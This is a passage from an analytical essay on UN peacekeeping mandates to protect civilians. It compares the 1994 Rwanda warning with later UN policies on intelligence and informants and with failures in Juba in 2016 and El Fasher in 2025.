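The words "within their means" leave the commander to judge how long he must hold out and how many casualties he should accept. The Belgians at the school might have held off an attack or two, but probably could not have stayed for weeks without reinforcements. An officer who does not want to fight can nearly always say that he lacks the means, and it is hard to prove him wrong.

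The panel also warned that a general promise of protection would raise hopes that the UN could not meet. Hundreds of thousands of civilians were at risk in the areas where UN forces were then working, and the troops could have protected only a small fraction of them. The panel insisted that the Council give any force with such a mandate the specific resources to carry it out.

### What a commander could do today

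By March 2014 the Council had given 13 operations a mandate to protect civilians, and the nine still running employed about 97 per cent of the UN's uniformed peacekeepers. The UN Department of Peace Operations, the successor to the department Annan ran in 1994, sets out current instructions for operations with this mandate in *The Protection of Civilians in United Nations Peacekeeping* (2023).

Under this policy, a threat includes violence that has a "realistic potential to occur". It need not be imminent unless the mission's mandate says so. Once a mission identifies a concrete threat of attack, it must try to stop the attack before it begins, if necessary by "neutralising the source of the threat". Missions may act without the host government when it is unable or unwilling to protect people, or when its own forces threaten them. A commander with Dallaire's information and such a mandate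 would have a good argument for seizing the weapons.

He might still have to visit the president first. The policy says that when the threat comes from a government's own forces, missions should normally start with political talks at the highest level, including by sharing what they know about the perpetrators. Headquarters ordered something similar on 11 January, but the policy also requires missions to be ready to step in physically if talks fail or there is no time for them. Since the informant expected to hand out the weapons within a day or two, UNAMIR could have argued that there was no time.

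In the policy, the UN Department of Peace Operations also acknowledges that standing up to a host government may exceed a mission's capabilities, endanger peacekeepers or lead the government to withdraw its consent. Riza worried about the same dangers. But the department also writes that the traditional principles of consent, impartiality and restraint "can never be an excuse for failure to protect civilians".

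A commander would have less freedom to help an informant, because the mission must ask UN headquarters for guidance first. It can then protect someone who is in danger for cooperating with it, for instance by posting armed guards outside his house. Dallaire asked headquarters in his cable for guidance on protecting his informant, and headquarters turned him down.

### Telling the Council

In its best-known sentence, the Brahimi panel wrote that UN officials should tell the Council what "it needs to know, not what it wants to hear". The panel was referring mainly to the planning of new missions, for which officials had been requesting only as many troops as they thought governments would accept, as they did for UNAMIR in 1993. It wrote that officials who censored themselves in this way set themselves up to fail and then to take the blame.

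Read literally, this rule would not have required headquarters to show Dallaire's cable to the Council in January 1994, because it applies when the Council is "formulating or changing mission mandates", and the Council was doing neither at the time. The rule fits February better, when UNAMIR was repeatedly asking for a more active role and only the Council could decide whether to grant it.

The panel also wanted governments that contribute soldiers to a mission to attend the Secretariat's briefings of the Council on crises that threaten those soldiers' safety, or on new interpretations of when the mission may use force. Belgium would have qualified for both kinds of briefing in January 1994. It learned of the threat to its soldiers from UNAMIR in Kigali, but the Council members who could have strengthened the mandate did not discuss the threat with the Belgians.

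On 7 April 2004, ten years after the genocide began, Annan announced that he would appoint a special adviser on the prevention of genocide. The first was Juan Méndez, an Argentine human rights lawyer. The adviser's job is to collect information about possible genocides and warn the Secretary-General. A commander in Dallaire's position would now have someone outside the peacekeeping department responsible for taking his warning seriously. But the adviser depends on the Secretary-General to pass warnings on to the Security Council, which is one of the steps where Dallaire's warning stopped in 1994.

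The UN's failure in Sri Lanka in 2009 showed that the old habits had survived. In the last months of the civil war, the army killed very large numbers of Tamil civilians while UN officials withheld casualty figures from governments. An internal review in 2012 called the UN's conduct a systemic failure. Ban Ki-moon, who had succeeded Annan as Secretary-General, responded in 2013 with an initiative called Human Rights up Front. Staff throughout the UN, including those working on aid or development, were to treat serious abuses as warnings of something worse and speak up about them. Their superiors were to back them even if it annoyed the host government.

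The initiative depended on the Secretary-General continuing to press for it. After António Guterres took over in 2017, it lost prominence and officials absorbed its work into his wider plans for preventing conflict. That year Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country. Gert Rosenthal, a former foreign minister of Guatemala, reviewed the UN's conduct there and concluded in 2019 that the failure had again been systemic. UN officials in Myanmar had disagreed about whether to speak out or keep good relations with the government, much as those in Sri Lanka had.

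### Judging an informant

The Brahimi panel also proposed an office in New York to gather and analyse information about conflicts. Governments never agreed to create it, partly because some did not want the UN collecting intelligence about their affairs.

The UN sent a force to Mali in 2013, and attackers killed 174 of its peacekeepers over ten years, according to UN Peacekeeping. Attacks there convinced officials that missions needed to know much more about the threats around them. On 26 May 2017 headquarters sent every mission a policy on "peacekeeping-intelligence". Some governments objected to parts of it, and headquarters revised the policy in 2019. The International Peace Institute's *Finding the UN Way* (2020) notes that because of these objections the new version does not define the term.

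The revised policy, the UN Department of Peace Operations' *Peacekeeping-Intelligence* (2019), sets out a cycle in which mission leaders decide what they need to know, staff collect the information and store it in a form that allows comparison, analysts work out what it means, and the mission passes the result to the people who need it. Missions must also have ways to corroborate what they collect. They may accept intelligence from governments, but their own work must be independent of any national intelligence service. UNAMIR had no analysts of its own and relied on Major Hock in Brussels.

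The UN Department of Peace Operations' *Acquisition of Information from Human Sources for Peacekeeping-Intelligence (HPKI)* (2020) added more detailed rules on informants. Officers must give each source an alias and work in pairs when they meet him. They grade the source's reliability with a letter and the credibility of each piece of information with a number.

Grading each claim separately would have been useful in January 1994, because Turatsinze's claims were not all equally credible. After Deme saw the rifles in the MRND's headquarters, UNAMIR could have raised its grade for the claim about the caches and left the claim about the order to register Tutsi as unconfirmed. Officials in New York and Brussels tended to ask whether they could trust the informant as a whole. With separate grades, they could have acted on the weapons while still investigating his other claims.

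The guidelines would also have made it harder to carry out headquarters' order of 11 January. They say that a source's safety must take precedence over other considerations, and that the head of the mission should consult the source's handlers or the department in New York before giving outsiders information that might expose him. The detailed warning to the MRND's leaders carried this risk.

Other rules could have stopped UNAMIR from using the informant at all. Missions may not use employees of the host state, or people affiliated with it, as sources unless the state agrees in advance. This protects the state's sovereignty, but it fails when the state itself is the threat. Turatsinze worked for the president's party and said he dealt directly with the army's chief of staff. If this made him "affiliated", UNAMIR would have needed the government's permission to ask him about the government's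 own militia.

The UN Department of Peace Operations also forbids giving a source anything he wants, not only money, in exchange for information. Turatsinze would not show UNAMIR his lists of Tutsi without protection. Under these rules, the mission could have helped him because he was in danger, since it must protect its sources from retaliation. But it could not have offered him a flight out of Rwanda in exchange for the lists, even though that might have been the only way to get them.

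Officers may keep a source's name confidential, but they may not hide that they work for the UN. An officer who concealed his employer to make a visit like Deme's to the MRND's headquarters would be breaking the rules today.

### What missions have done with their authority

The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (2014) examined the new mandates in eight missions for its *Evaluation of the implementation and results of protection of civilians mandates*. It reviewed the Secretary-General's reports for 2010 to 2013, which described 507 incidents involving attacks on civilians. The missions reported an immediate response to 101 of these, or 20 per cent, and none during any of the ten deadliest attacks. In most cases peacekeepers were not present when the attack happened, and when they were, they almost never used force. Only three missions said they had ever fired a shot with lethal intent.

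These figures make the missions look somewhat worse than they were. The 507 do not include attacks that peacekeepers prevented, and the reports may have left out some responses. The auditors found good evidence that missions had often prevented violence. In December 2011 about 8,000 armed young men from the Lou Nuer, an ethnic group in South Sudan, advanced on the town of Pibor. The UN mission moved armoured carriers into their path in support of the national army, and the attackers withdrew. But the same men had just destroyed the neighbouring town of Likuangole, where UN troops were present but did not use force.

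All eight missions had legal authority to use force, so an unclear mandate cannot be the main explanation. The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services found that many contingents in effect answered to two commanders. Officers who received a UN order would telephone their own capital and follow its advice, even when it contradicted the order. Marchal had consulted Brussels in much the same way in January 1994. Some governments had also placed written or unwritten limits on what their soldiers could do. The office knew of no case in which a mission had told the Security Council that a unit had disobeyed its force commander.

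Soldiers also feared being court-martialled or sent home if they used too much force. "There are penalties for action, but no penalties for inaction," one interviewee said.

Mission leaders could still read a broad mandate narrowly. When M23 rebels took the Congolese city of Goma in November 2012, UN officials argued that their troops could fight only in support of the Congolese army, which had fled. The mission had a separate mandate to protect civilians, but its leaders chose not to invoke it. Their argument was weaker than the one headquarters had used against Dallaire, who had no mandate to protect civilians.

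In 2013 the Council authorised a special brigade in the Congo to carry out "targeted offensive operations", and the M23 surrendered that year. The auditors took this as a sign that a clear mandate matters most. But the governments that supplied the brigade's troops had also agreed to let them fight, and it is hard to know whether the mandate or that agreement mattered more. In January 2025 the M23 captured Goma again while UN troops were still in the city.

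### Juba, July 2016

The clearest case of a mission that had both a warning and a mandate but failed to act comes from South Sudan. In July 2016, soldiers loyal to President Salva Kiir fought those of his rival, Riek Machar, in the capital, Juba. Patrick Cammaert, a retired Dutch general, investigated the UN mission's response. Ban (2016) sent the Security Council a summary of the investigation in *Letter dated 1 November 2016 from the Secretary-General*.

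The mission had received timely and accurate signs that fighting was coming, but had not prepared properly for it. On the afternoon of 11 July, government soldiers broke into Terrain camp, a private compound 1.2 kilometres from the UN base, where about 70 civilians were staying. Residents telephoned the UN at about half past three. Over the following hours, the soldiers robbed, beat and raped people in the camp and murdered at least one.

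The mission's operations centre asked several times for a force to go to the camp. The base had more than 1,800 infantry from China, Ethiopia, India and Nepal, but every contingent refused, saying its troops were fully committed. South Sudan's highest-ranking general sent an officer to help a UN force through the checkpoint outside the base, but no force came. South Sudanese security agents got most of the residents out by seven in the evening. Three female foreign aid workers remained at the camp overnight, until a private security company fetched them at about seven the next morning.

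The contingents had some excuse, because in three days of fighting two Chinese peacekeepers had died, bullets and shells had struck 182 buildings on the base, and thousands of displaced people had fled into it. But Cammaert blamed poor leadership and a confused chain of command for leaving most of the infantry underused. The phrase "within their means" was a problem because each contingent decided for itself that it had nothing to spare.

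Cammaert recommended that the UN investigate whenever peacekeepers fail to act against an attack within one kilometre of a base, and hold commanders and their governments accountable. This rule would not have covered Terrain camp, which was 200 metres beyond that limit. The 2023 policy avoids the problem by requiring an inquiry or review after violence "in proximity to a UN base", or when the mission should have known about an imminent threat and failed to respond within its capabilities.

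Ban also dismissed the mission's force commander, Johnson Ondieki of Kenya. Kenya objected that he was taking the blame for wider failures and announced that it would withdraw its troops. The UN depends on governments to volunteer soldiers, so it risks losing troops when it punishes inaction.

### El Fasher

The UN had a force in Darfur, in western Sudan, until the end of 2020. It had no troops there when a militia carried out a massacre in the Darfuri city of El Fasher in October 2025.

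The militia, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), had been fighting Sudan's army since April 2023. Nathaniel Raymond directs a Yale University laboratory that tracks atrocities with satellite images. In *Written Testimony*, Raymond (2026) told a British parliamentary committee that by July 2023 his team expected the RSF to attack as many as 1.5 million people in and around the city, mostly from the Fur and Zaghawa ethnic groups. He based this forecast on the pattern of burned villages and the militia's killing of Masalit civilians further west.

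By his account, he privately briefed members of the Security Council that month. When British diplomats asked what could prevent a massacre, he proposed sending a brigade from the UN mission in South Sudan, under a new mandate, before the roads dried out and the RSF could use them. He thought there were about four months left. He admitted that the force would need aircraft, field hospitals and an agreement with Sudan's government, and that the Council was unlikely to send it.

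The RSF besieged El Fasher for more than eighteen months. Raymond's team published nearly 70 reports during the siege, and he says it briefed British officials privately more than two dozen times. In June 2024 the Council demanded that the RSF lift the siege, but it sent no troops to enforce this.

When the city fell, RSF soldiers filmed themselves killing people. The UN's human rights office concluded that they killed at least 6,000 people in the first six days, and a UN fact-finding mission found "hallmarks of genocide". Raymond's laboratory estimates that as many as 60,000 people may have died, based partly on what appear to be piles of bodies in satellite images. That figure is much less certain than the UN's minimum, and the RSF spent months burning and burying the evidence.

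In 1994 most members of the Council could say that nobody had told them. If Raymond is right about the briefing, members in 2023 received a specific warning more than two years in advance. It came from a team that did not need asylum and had images others could check, but this better information did not make governments more willing to send soldiers.

It is less certain that a UN force would have saved the city. Five of the ten deadliest attacks in the auditors' 2014 study took place in Darfur while the UN had troops there, and that mission seemed to have ruled out force because it thought itself too weak. Raymond adds that the mission had created "potential kill boxes" for a later attacker by gathering displaced people into large camps around El Fasher. A new brigade would have needed governments willing to let it fight the RSF, and casualties would have been likely.

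In October 2025 the UN also announced that it would cut its peacekeepers by about a quarter, or 13,000 to 14,000 soldiers and police, because governments, above all the United States, had not paid what they owed. The Brahimi panel had wanted larger and better-equipped forces. The remaining missions must still protect civilians, but with fewer people, so commanders will more often be right when they report that a threat is beyond their capabilities.
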